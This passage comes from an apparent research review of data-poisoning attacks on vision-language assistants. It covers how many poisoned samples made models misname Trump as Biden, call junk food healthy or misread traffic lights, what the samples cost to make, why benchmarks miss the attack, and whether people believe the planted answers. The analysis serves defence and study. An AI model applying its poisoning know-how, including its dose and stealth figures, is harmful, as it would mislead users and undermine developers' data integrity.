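Clean accuracy is the share of held-out pictures of the destination concept about which the model still answers correctly. In the Trump task, it is the share of Biden photos for which the model says "Biden". Jian and Yang report clean accuracy for every attack, and it is usually close to the figure for a model trained on unaltered pictures.

High clean accuracy rules out a symmetric swap, but not a model that calls everybody Biden. Such a model would score 100% on both attack success and clean accuracy, although a user would notice the error on the first photo of anybody else. To rule this out, a tester also needs photos of other people, such as Barack Obama, Boris Johnson and a few private individuals. Neither team reports such a test.

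Clean accuracy also helps in interpreting a low success rate. When Jian and Yang trained InternVL3.5-8B on pictures made for Qwen3-VL-2B, the model called Trump "Biden" in only 12.5% of his photos. But it also named Biden in only 12.0% of his own photos, mainly because InternVL models often decline to identify people, so the attack may have worked well on the photos for which the model gave a name. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, named Biden correctly in 84.5% of his photos and called Trump "Biden" in 16.0%, so the transferred pictures had little effect on it.

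One remedy is to leave refusals out of the count. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with ambiguous answers when testing false facts implanted in text-only models. If a model answers "Biden" for 25 photos and "Trump" for 25, and refuses for 150, the attack succeeded on 12.5% of all photos but on 50% of those where the model gave a name. Reporting both percentages and the number of refusals would be clearer than reporting either percentage alone. Jian and Yang's judge had an "unclear" label that could have supplied the number of refusals, but they don't report it.

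Both teams also tested their poisoned models on the general benchmarks VizWiz and GQA. Jian and Yang required the model to answer in a word or short phrase. A VizWiz answer earns credit according to how well it matches the answers people gave, and a GQA answer must match the reference answer exactly, apart from capital letters and punctuation.

Poisoning barely changed the models' benchmark scores. In the traffic-light attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, the VizWiz score fell from 37.9% without poisoning to 37.6% at a 5% poison rate, and the GQA score from 57.6% to 57.3%. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2. This shows that poisoning didn't damage the models' general performance, which matters to an attacker because a developer would probably investigate a sudden drop.

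A benchmark score is almost no help in detecting whether a model misnames one person. If one benchmark question in 1,000 depended on recognising Trump, a model that got all of those questions wrong would lose at most 0.1 points. On the traffic-light task, the GQA score varied by more than that between poison rates, falling to 56.9% at 2% poison and then rising again at higher rates. A developer who saw a 0.1-point change would therefore have no reason to suspect poisoning.

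Requiring one-word answers also hides persuasive misinformation, since a model can't argue for a claim in one word. To find a planted claim, a developer would have to ask the right question about the right kind of picture and let the model answer at length.

### What a single question leaves out

Both teams score the model on a single answer to one question about one picture. Xu and colleagues varied the wording of the question, as did Jian and Yang, but neither team asked a follow-up. Real users often continue the conversation. A driver told that the fuel light is on might reply that the tank is full, and someone told that a photo shows Biden might say that it looks like Trump. The success rate doesn't measure whether the poisoned model would then correct itself at once or make up a reason why it was right.

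The success rate also doesn't measure what else the poisoning changed, such as the names the model gives Trump's relatives or what it writes about his politics.

Slocum and colleagues' experiments show what fuller tests could look like. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model, and went beyond asking direct questions about them. For the false fact that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the false fact in a four-turn conversation.

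These tests revealed differences between models that direct questions could not. Models that were only told in their prompt to believe the false fact used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on thousands of invented documents about the fact mostly defended it throughout the debate, and some tried to persuade the other model. Models held a false fact less firmly if it contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

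It is uncertain whether poisoned VLMs would keep to their false claims under follow-up questions, because a few dozen captions are far fewer than the 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. The claim that hamburgers are healthy contradicts much of the model's training data, so the model might abandon it when asked about similar foods, such as fries. The claim "The man in this photo is Joe Biden" doesn't conflict with the language model's knowledge of the world. The only evidence against it is in the picture, and poisoning has changed how the model interprets the picture, so asking "are you sure?" may not help much.

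Asking a model to find its own errors can also give a misleadingly good result. The model with the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated it. Similarly, a poisoned assistant could find the error in a text that calls a hamburger health food, and still describe a hamburger in a user's photo as healthy.

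## How many poisoned examples are needed

Xu and colleagues always used 3,500 clean training pairs, so 50 poison samples meant a poison rate of 1.4%. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poison samples or on their share of the training data.

How worrying these attacks are depends on whether they need a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training set. If a fixed number is enough, one person with 50 doctored pictures could poison a training set of any size, and larger sets would only give attackers more chances to insert them. If attacks need a fixed share, poisoning a large developer's training set would take thousands of examples, which few people could supply besides those who provide much of the data, such as a contractor.

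The poisoning rate also affects how likely a reviewer is to see a poison sample. A reviewer who reads 100 random examples has about a 76% chance of seeing at least one if 1.4% of the examples are poisoned, but less than a 2% chance if 50 out of 300,000 are. Even a reviewer who sees a clean-label sample might well approve it.

### The doses that worked

Xu and colleagues tested eight amounts of poisoned data on LLaVA-1.5, from 5 to 200 samples. On the naming tasks, the attack began to have a large effect at 30 samples, or 0.86% of the clean set, where its success rate passed 60%. The success rate rises steeply between 30 and 50 samples, so testing with slightly too few can make the attack look much weaker than it is.

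The paper plots the persuasion results for LLaVA-1.5 as curves. For MiniGPT-v2, another open vision-language model, it reports success rates above 50% with about 50 poisoned samples across the two naming and two persuasion tasks. The video-game result may mean little if MiniGPT-v2, without poisoning, already gave the target answer as often as LLaVA-1.5 did.

Jian and Yang report their doses as rates. Their clean set held 12,283 preference pairs, so 2% is about 246 poisoned pairs and 5% is about 614. The table uses the same terms for both sets of experiments.

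| Task | Model | Clean set | Poison samples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump called Biden | LLaVA-1.5 | 3,500 | 50 | 1.4% | over 95% |
| Engine light called fuel light | LLaVA-1.5 | 3,500 | 50 | 1.4% | over 80% |
| Trump called Biden | Qwen3-VL-2B | 12,283 | 246 | 2% | 79.8% |
| Red light called green | Qwen3-VL-2B | 12,283 | 246 | 2% | 98.0% |
| Red car called blue | Qwen3-VL-2B | 12,283 | 614 | 5% | 66.5% |
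| Junk food called healthy | Qwen3-VL-8B | 12,283 | 246 | 2% | 87.0% |
| Junk food called healthy | Qwen3-VL-8B | 12,283 | 614 | 5% | 98.0% |
| Junk food called healthy | InternVL3.5-8B | 12,283 | 246 | 2% | 48.5% |
| Junk food called healthy | InternVL3.5-8B | 12,283 | 614 | 5% | 73.5% |

The study with the larger clean set also used more poison samples, and the poisoning rates are similar. This is only weak evidence that attacks need a constant rate, because the two teams used different attacks on different models at different stages of training, and Jian and Yang passed through the data twice while Xu and colleagues passed through it once. The table shows that the number of poison samples needed depends heavily on the task. On the same model, 246 pairs were nearly always enough to make it call red lights green, while 614 pairs made it call red cars blue only two thirds of the time.

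The attacker also needs fewer photos than preference pairs. Jian and Yang's candidates for the Trump task averaged about four pairs per photo of Biden. If each chosen photo supplied that many, 246 pairs would need only about 60 photos. A developer who checks for repeated pictures might notice the repetition, but repeated pictures are normal in this kind of data, and the clean pairs also averaged more than two per image.

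Adding more pairs brings diminishing returns. Jian and Yang picked the strongest pairs first, so each increase in the poisoning rate added weaker ones. At 8%, the highest rate they tried, they needed 983 pairs, which is 82% of the candidate pairs for Trump and 90% of those for cars.

Attackers need more poisoned examples when the pictures are altered before training or when the poison is made with a different model. When Jian and Yang randomly resized or cropped the poisoned pictures before training, the traffic-light attack reached about 90% success at a 4% poison rate, compared with 98% at a 2% rate with unaltered pictures. Raising the poison rate also recovered some of the success lost when Xu and colleagues used two other models to make poison for LLaVA-1.5. The success rate rose consistently with the poison rate for both models, except in the junk-food attack with samples from MiniGPT-v2,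 so more poisoned pictures don't always make up for a poor match between models.

### Fifty samples in a larger training set

The clean set of 3,500 pairs is small next to the original LLaVA's 158,000 examples or the Qwen Team's 1.2 million. The table shows how many poison samples each interpretation of the Trump result would imply at those sizes. The last column assumes the original proportion of one poison sample for every 70 clean ones.

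| Clean examples | Share that 50 samples would make up | Samples needed at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 1.4% | 50 |
| 158,000 | 0.032% | about 2,260 |
| 300,000 | 0.017% | about 4,290 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.004% | about 17,140 |

In a training set of 300,000 samples, 50 poisoned ones would still make the assistant misname Trump under the constant-count hypothesis. Under the constant-rate hypothesis they would have no effect, because 50 in 300,000 is the same proportion as about half a sample in 3,500.

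Someone could test whether the number of poison samples or their share of the training data matters by training on clean sets of 3,500, 35,000 and 350,000 pairs and trying the same range of doses on each. The three curves will coincide when plotted against whichever one matters. Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang each used a clean set of only one size, so neither paper's results can settle the question.

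### Evidence for a constant count

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as training sets grow comes from text-only models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The training sets grew in proportion to model size, as is normal, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish whenever a certain string of characters appeared.

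The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so it would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents if the attack required a fixed share of the training data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or roughly one poisoned document per billion tokens.

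Souly and colleagues then repeated the test during fine-tuning, which is closer to how assistants would be poisoned. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question ended with three particular Latin words. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

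They also fitted a formula to these results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poison samples. Without poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each additional poison sample shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which brings the success rate closer to 100%. The size of the training set matters little, and going from 3,500 examples to 300,000 would require only about four more poison samples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, and 300,000 is beyond the sizes they tested.

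A count that stays nearly constant in one setup can still differ in another. In another test on GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, raised the number of poison samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The 50-sample figure in Shadowcast therefore depends partly on how Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5.

Poisoning can also depend on the rate when the outcome is different. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of a text model's pretraining data and measured how much worse it became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed a power law in the poison rate,

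Δ ≈ C ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in the model's error measure, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted constants that changed with model size and training time. They didn't plant a particular behaviour or measure attack success, so this doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues. General quality averages over everything the model does, and clean data supports nearly all of it. A response to a rare string depends only on the few documents that contain the string.

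If both results carry over to image assistants, a fixed number of poison samples would harm general performance less as the training set grew, but the planted behavior would remain. General benchmarks would then be even less likely to reveal poisoning in a large model than in a small one.

### Why a famous face differs from a trigger

The constant count probably does not carry over to misnaming, because every attack that Souly and colleagues tested uses a trigger. A trigger such as a string of three Latin words hardly ever appears in ordinary data, so adding clean text does not teach the model a different response to it. By contrast, the model can already name Trump correctly in a photo, and the clean data may include more photos of him with the right name.

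In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, but most of that data consisted of harmless instructions. The examples that directly competed with the poison were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and there were always exactly as many of these as poison samples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison, but not what happens when the number of competing examples also grows.

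On the other hand, Trump's face may work much like a trigger, since the encoder places only pictures of him and a few lookalikes in the same region of its feature space. If the clean set has no photos of him, none of its examples directly contradicts the poison. This may be close to what happened in Shadowcast.

Jian and Yang's displacement scores, which estimate how far one training step on an example moves the model towards the attacker's answer, make it possible to work out roughly when each hypothesis would hold. Their condition for reversing the model's preference is a rate, because each step in their analysis averages over the whole training set and the number of steps is fixed. In practice, a developer who adds data usually trains for more steps, so that the model still sees every example the same number of times. The longer training cancels the averaging. To a first approximation,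 the total movement is proportional to

Kψ_p + Nψ_c

where K and N are the numbers of poison and clean examples and ψ_p and ψ_c are their average scores. If the clean examples have nothing to do with Trump, ψ_c is close to zero, N drops out and only the poison count matters.

Now suppose that the clean set contains R photos of Trump with his correct name, each of which moves the model back by ψ_r. If the attacker needs K₀ poison samples when there are no such photos, the number needed becomes

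K = K₀ + R(ψ_r / ψ_p)

If K₀ is 50 and each correct photo cancels one poison sample, a set of 300,000 examples with 30 correctly named photos of Trump would require 80 poison samples. If 1% of the examples were such photos, it would require 3,050. If correct photos keep the same share as the set grows, the number of poison samples needed eventually grows in proportion to the set, which is the constant-rate hypothesis.

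So the two hypotheses may both be right, for different training sets. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how many clean examples concern the same person, and the total size of the set is a poor guide to that. A few hundred labelled news photos of Trump might do more to protect his name than a million extra examples about charts and handwriting, which might not protect it at all.

This calculation is rough because it assumes that the scores stay the same throughout training. Jian and Yang found that their poison pairs had lower scores after training than before, so each pair had less left to add. The strength of a correct photo probably changes too. A model that already names Trump learns little from another correct example, but it learns more once the poison has made the right name less probable. Correct photos would therefore counteract the poison most when the attack is succeeding.

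Genuine examples may strongly counteract poisoned ones. True texts mostly outweighed false ones about the same facts in Churina and colleagues' models, and a fifth of genuine photos undid much of Miao and colleagues' protection. Neither study tested Shadowcast, and Miao and colleagues' altered photos didn't teach a competing name, so the genuine photos had less to counteract.

### A test with 200,000 training examples

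*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes poisoning on a much larger multimodal set, but for a different purpose. The attacker wants the model to reveal pieces of its training data, called secrets, that it would normally be unlikely to repeat. The experiment used three open VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, and 200,000 training samples. The attacker chose 100 of those samples as targets and made 100 poison samples for each. Poisoning raised the extraction rate for these secrets from 1–7% to 98%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

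The 100 poisoned samples for each target make up 0.05% of the training set, far below the 1.4% in Shadowcast. This suggests that a small number of poisoned samples can still work when a model is fine-tuned on a large set of image examples.

But the attack used 10,000 poison samples in total, or 5% of the set, and samples made for one target may have helped with the others, so attacking a single target with 100 samples might work less well. The aim is also easier in one respect, because the training data already contains each secret and no conflicting answer. To make an assistant call Trump "Biden", the poison has to replace a correct answer.

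### Training on clean data afterwards

Clean examples seem to weaken the attack more when they come after the poison than when they are mixed in with it. In the tests on Llama, mixing in as many as 100,000 clean examples made little difference. When Souly and colleagues instead put the poisoned part of the data first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Presumably the mixed-in poison kept reinforcing the behaviour until the end of training.

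Clean examples that directly correct the behavior work much faster. Souly and colleagues took copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that had been poisoned to answer in German after the trigger, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. The copies had learned the behavior from 90 or 180 poisoned samples among 10,000, so the correction needed a similar number of examples.

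For an assistant that misnames Trump, the equivalent would be a second round of training with photos of him and his correct name. A developer who suspected the problem could probably fix it easily. But developers don't collect corrections for a mistake they don't know about, and an ordinary second round may contain no politicians. In that case, the only protection is the slower effect of unrelated clean training, which depends on how long the second round lasts.

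The effect of poisoning may last longer under some conditions. Souly and colleagues used poisoned data to teach a partly pretrained model to switch languages, and the behavior faded only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. They tried three ways of mixing in the poison. All three worked almost perfectly at first, but the behavior faded differently in each. They declined to draw a general rule from three cases.

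### How well known the person is

Xu and colleagues, and Jian and Yang, tested only one pair of people, both presidents of the United States. Their results therefore don't show how the number of poisoned examples needed depends on a person's fame, and fame could plausibly raise or lower that number.

A famous person should be harder to rename because the model starts with a strong preference for the right name. In Jian and Yang's analysis, a stronger starting preference raises the threshold the poison has to reach. A famous person's photos are also more likely to appear in the clean data with the correct name. For a deputy mayor in a small town, the model may have no name to displace, and the clean data would probably have no photos of them. Miao and colleagues' results with private people suggest that teaching a model a name for a face it can't already name takes few poisoned examples.

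But fame also helps an attacker, because there are plenty of photos to imitate, taken from many angles and in different light. An image encoder trained on thousands of pictures of someone probably places new ones close together, so poison aimed at one photo also affects the others. For a less famous person, such as the deputy mayor, the encoder may scatter photos among those of other people of similar age and build. The attack might then miss many of the deputy mayor's photos or affect photos of strangers.

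The results for objects are inconclusive. The attack needed fewer samples for Trump than for the warning light, although a president's face is surely more familiar to a model than a dashboard symbol. Other variation among dashboard photos, such as how much of the picture the light takes up, may have mattered more than familiarity.

A useful experiment would rank, say, 20 people by how reliably the clean model names them, then find how many poison samples it takes to make a model misname each person in half of the test photos. It would also need to record how many photos of each person the clean data contains, because an apparent effect of fame might come from clean photos diluting the poisoned ones.

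### What the samples cost to make

Xu and colleagues needed 86 seconds on average to make a poison image with LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder on a single NVIDIA A4000, a workstation graphics card. At that rate, 50 images take about 72 minutes, and 200, their largest dose, take just under five hours. Each image's text comes from one captioning step and one paraphrasing step.

Computing time would hardly stop an attacker even if the rate were what mattered. Making the 4,290 samples for a clean set of 300,000 would take a little over four days on the same card, and making the 17,140 for a set of 1.2 million would take about 17 days. Finding the pictures would be more work. Xu and colleagues started with over 500 images for each concept and kept about 400. At that ratio, an attacker who needed thousands of different photos would have a lot of sorting to do, and there may not be that many suitable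 photos of a minor figure.

DPOison-VL takes more computing power because the calculation for each picture also involves the language model. Jian and Yang made their pictures on four H100 data-centre processors and estimate that all the experiments in their main results took about 600 processor-hours. They don't break this down by picture or separate the time spent making the poison from the time spent training the models.

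## Whether such answers change what people believe

Poison samples are easy to make, but a planted answer is of little use to an attacker unless people believe it. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jian and Yang tested whether people believe such answers. The best evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to AI-written arguments and to AI systems that misread pictures.

A text can be called persuasive because it reads well, because it gives reasons, or because it changes what its reader believes. The coherence and relevance ratings in Shadowcast mostly measured how well the answers read. The sample answers about vitamins and hand-eye coordination show that the poisoned models could also give reasons. Neither the ratings nor the attack success rate shows that a reader came to believe a hamburger is health food.

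A person can understand a fluent argument for eating hamburgers and still reject it, while a wrong statement about what a warning light means can change someone's mind without any argument. To find out whether a text changes beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they believe before and after reading it.

### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest experiments of this kind are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models. The model was told to persuade them of a stance on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement with the stance before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the chat moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

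The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, but when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

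Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than researchers usually find for video adverts. According to a summary of the paper, the conversations took three to five rounds, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

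The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations on political issues, and 2,782 rated their attitudes a second time. Among them, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment that asked people to donate to a charity, the effect was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

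The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). That result favors an attacker, but the claims concerned policy, and participants had nothing in front of them that contradicted the claims.

### A single answer

All these people had a conversation, whereas a user who uploads a photo may read one reply and move on. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some people only read a persuasive message of 200 words. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more than its message did, or 41% more, so the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives nearly the same result. A single text therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. For a poisoned assistant,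 this matters more than the advantage of conversation, which the researchers emphasise.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested something closer to a poisoned answer. Each of 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict and the person could revise the rating. One group saw only the verdict, such as "This is TRUE". The other also saw a one- or two-sentence reason written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

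A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. A poisoned model that only answered "yes" to the question about the hamburger could therefore still mislead people, and giving reasons would increase the effect by a little under half.

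Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason didn't logically support the verdict than when it did, which would cancel the average increase in belief from giving a reason. The poisoned models' answers vary in how well their reasons support their claims. If a meal really consisted of fresh vegetables, it would be healthy, but having fun with a toy car is weak evidence that a child is exercising.

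People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were misled about as much as others. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one when it came with a reason.

The experiment used GPT-3, which is weak by current standards, but Danry and colleagues generated several explanations for each headline and kept the best, so the reasons were better than its typical output. They didn't retest people later, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes in belief lasted. A 2024 preprint by the same team, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, included a second sample of 610 people who rated trivia. Its printed trivia example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and a reply that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so at least one item had the truth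 backwards. The final paper reports results only for the headlines.

A separate study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), supports the finding about reasons. In it, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources and inconsistencies within an explanation made them rely less on wrong answers. A poisoned assistant that had to cite sources for its claim that fries are healthy would probably convince fewer people.

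### People who can see the picture

Unlike readers of a headline, users who ask about a photo can look at what the answer describes. An experiment with photos of meals suggests that this often doesn't protect them from even the crudest errors.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some people worked alone. Others saw suggestions from a simulated AI, which listed the ingredients it had recognised and proposed replacements. On a quarter of the meals, the researchers made the AI miss the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommend replacing the one with the next most.

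On meals where the AI named the wrong ingredient, people working alone picked the right one 49% of the time. People who immediately saw the AI's suggestion picked the right one 8% of the time and the AI's wrong one 64% of the time. The picture was on the screen throughout.

This error closely resembles one of the poisoned answers in Shadowcast. The simulated AI left the most important item out of its list of ingredients, and the poisoned LLaVA model described a hamburger and fries as tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Readers of such a list tend to check whether the listed items are there and may not look for what is missing.

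Buçinca and colleagues also tried three ways of making people think first. Some people had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Taken together, these measures raised the share of right answers to 27%, still far below the 49% that people got right working alone. People tended to prefer and trust the designs that protected them least.

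The experiment measured participants' choices, which don't always reflect their beliefs. Participants were doing a 15-minute online task for $2.50, and some may have accepted the suggestion to finish sooner. The task also required knowing which foods contain carbohydrates, and half of the unaided answers were wrong, so the result may not extend to a food that nearly everyone knows is unhealthy.

Studies of face recognition show a similar effect. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label giving someone else's decision on whether the faces matched. The label shifted their ratings, and it made no difference whether they thought a computer or a human had made the decision. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier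 experiment in which wrong labels lowered people's accuracy even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people followed the algorithm more when masks hid part of the faces.

Deferring to the machine can be reasonable. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that modern face recognition is often much better than the average person. But the people in these studies were mostly judging strangers. Few adults would accept a wrong name for Donald Trump, but many more would accept one for a deputy mayor, or for a foreign minister in a news photo, because a user who has never seen the person has nothing to compare the name with.

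People can be misled even about events they watched themselves. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot interviewed people who had watched a CCTV video of a robbery. When someone wrongly agreed that the robbers had come by car, the chatbot confirmed it and explained why the detail mattered, which strengthened false memories of the event. A user who keeps a photo can check it again, but someone who asked about a picture while scrolling through a news feed may remember only the answer.

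### What carries over to a poisoned assistant

The persuasion experiments used models instructed to persuade, whereas a poisoned assistant has no such instructions and gives one false answer to a factual question, usually in a few sentences. Its effect should be smaller, because persuasion depends so much on the amount of information. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to replies of about 50 words, sent at human speed, the models made about 12 claims and lost roughly a third of their advantage over the control conversation. The poisoned answer about the hamburger contains perhaps five checkable claims.

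On the other hand, the user isn't expecting an argument. People in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to change their minds, which is one reason Nature Asia (2025) gives for doubting whether the results would hold in real political life. Someone who asks what a warning light means has no reason to be on guard. People who ask usually don't know the answer, so they are probably also easier to mislead than a random sample of the public.

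A poisoned assistant also has a better record than the systems in these experiments. Danry and colleagues' system was wrong half the time and Buçinca and colleagues' a quarter of the time, and people still followed both. A poisoned model answers nearly every other question as well as a clean one, so a regular user will have many good experiences with it before the planted error appears. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some people with high trust in chatbots accepted answers without checking them, even when they had fact-checking tools. Others checked an answer by asking the same chatbot again. A poisoned assistant would usually repeat the false answer, which might make the user more confident in it. People with little trust in chatbots still started from the first answer when they looked elsewhere.

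It is harder to compare opinions about policy with beliefs about facts. Nobody can prove a participant wrong for favouring a higher tax, so it is easy to change position. But one clear piece of evidence, such as the word "CHECK" on the dashboard, can show whether a claim about a photo is true. Danry and colleagues' headlines are therefore a better guide, although their readers had no evidence to look at.

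A false answer may change what a user believes about one image without changing their general beliefs. A user might accept that a pictured hamburger meal is healthy because the assistant lists the vegetables in it, and still think hamburgers are bad for you. A user who believes that a photo shows Biden may wrongly conclude that he attended the pictured event, without changing their opinion of him. The political experiments measured general attitudes, which an attacker would need to change to shift public opinion. But a wrong belief about one dashboard light is enough to cause harm.

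The effect of one answer would probably fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the 2026 follow-up about a seventh remained after five to ten months. But participants had only one or a few conversations, while an assistant repeats its error every time someone asks about the same subject. Nobody seems to have tested whether repetition prevents the effect from fading.

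The evidence suggests that a poisoned answer would often mislead people about things they don't already know, at least for a while. There is little reason to expect much effect when most people can judge the claim for themselves, as in the Trump and hamburger tasks.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would train one copy of a model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then randomly assign people to use one or the other. Everyone would see the same photos and ask the same questions. They would rate how strongly they believe the relevant claims before the session, immediately after it and some months later. Most of the photos would be unrelated to the attack, so that people would get used to an assistant that is usually right.

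People should get whatever the model produces, including the poisoned copy's failures. If researchers showed only the successful false answers, they would overestimate the harm. Let p be the share of false answers from the poisoned copy, b the share from the clean copy, and d the difference in belief between people who read a false answer and people who read a correct one. If d is about the same for every photo, the difference between the two groups is

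Δ = (p − b)d

Suppose d is 7 points on a 100-point scale. With the made-up figures used earlier for the video-game task, 90% false answers from the poisoned copy and 50% from the clean one, the average user's belief would change by only 2.8 points. For the Trump task, where p is over 95% and b is close to zero, the change would be almost the full 7 points. The comparison with correct answers also counts the harm to users who would have learned the truth from a clean assistant, which a before-and-after rating would miss.

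Two more groups of participants would make the results more useful. One would get a one-word version of the false answer, to show how much the reasons add to its persuasiveness. The other would get the answer without the photo, as in *Believing without Seeing* (2025), where people judged a VLM's answers without seeing the image. Comparing this second group with people who had the photo would show how much seeing it protects them from being misled. The comparison would also give a rough idea of the risk to blind users, although people who rely on such tools every day may have learned to be more sceptical.

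The later measurement is the expensive part. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

where δ is the difference that the researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. If σ is 25 points, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 7 points right after the answer. If only a seventh of the effect is left months later, researchers would need about 10,000 per group to detect the remaining point. Taking account of each person's first rating would reduce both numbers.

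Measuring how long a false belief lasts also raises an ethical problem. Danry and colleagues told participants at the end of the session that some of the feedback had been deceptive, which is good practice but prevented them from measuring this. Waiting several months to tell people would leave them misinformed in the meantime. A longer study would have to plant a harmless false belief about something few people know, such as the meaning of an obscure laundry symbol, rather than one about rashes, mushrooms or politicians.

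## Why these attacks might suit influence operations

People could plant false answers in an assistant for many reasons. A prankster might want to embarrass its developer, or a fast-food chain might want to sell more hamburgers. The most serious political use would be in an influence operation, an organised effort to shift what a public believes while hiding who is behind it or how it is done. For example, a government might run hundreds of fake social media accounts posing as local voters. A misleading television advert that a party pays for under its own name is not an influence operation, because viewers can see who is trying to persuade them.

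Xu and colleagues warn that poisoned assistants could be a severe threat for spreading misinformation. They don't ask whether an organisation with that aim would choose poisoning over its other options. It would have good reason to if six claims were true:

1. Ordinary questions bring out the falsehood.
2. The operator, meaning whoever runs the influence operation, can choose what the falsehood is about.
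3. People ask assistants who or what is in a picture, and they trust the reply.
4. Anyone who notices the falsehood takes it for an ordinary error.
5. The operator can get poison samples into data that a widely used assistant learns from.
6. Poisoning works better than cheaper ways of spreading the same falsehood.

All six conditions have to hold. Even a successfully planted falsehood is useless if nobody uses the assistant, and an operator who can get the same result with a website has no need to poison training data.

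### Ordinary questions bring out the falsehood

Xu and colleagues rate attacks on three kinds of model by reach, stealth and misleading text. An attack has reach if it affects people who ask everyday questions, stealth if a person who inspects the attacker's material sees nothing wrong, and misleading text if it makes the model write free-form sentences that mislead people.

| Attack | Reach | Stealth | Misleading text |
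|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the input to an image classifier | yes | yes | no |
| Altering the input to a text-only language model | no | no | yes |
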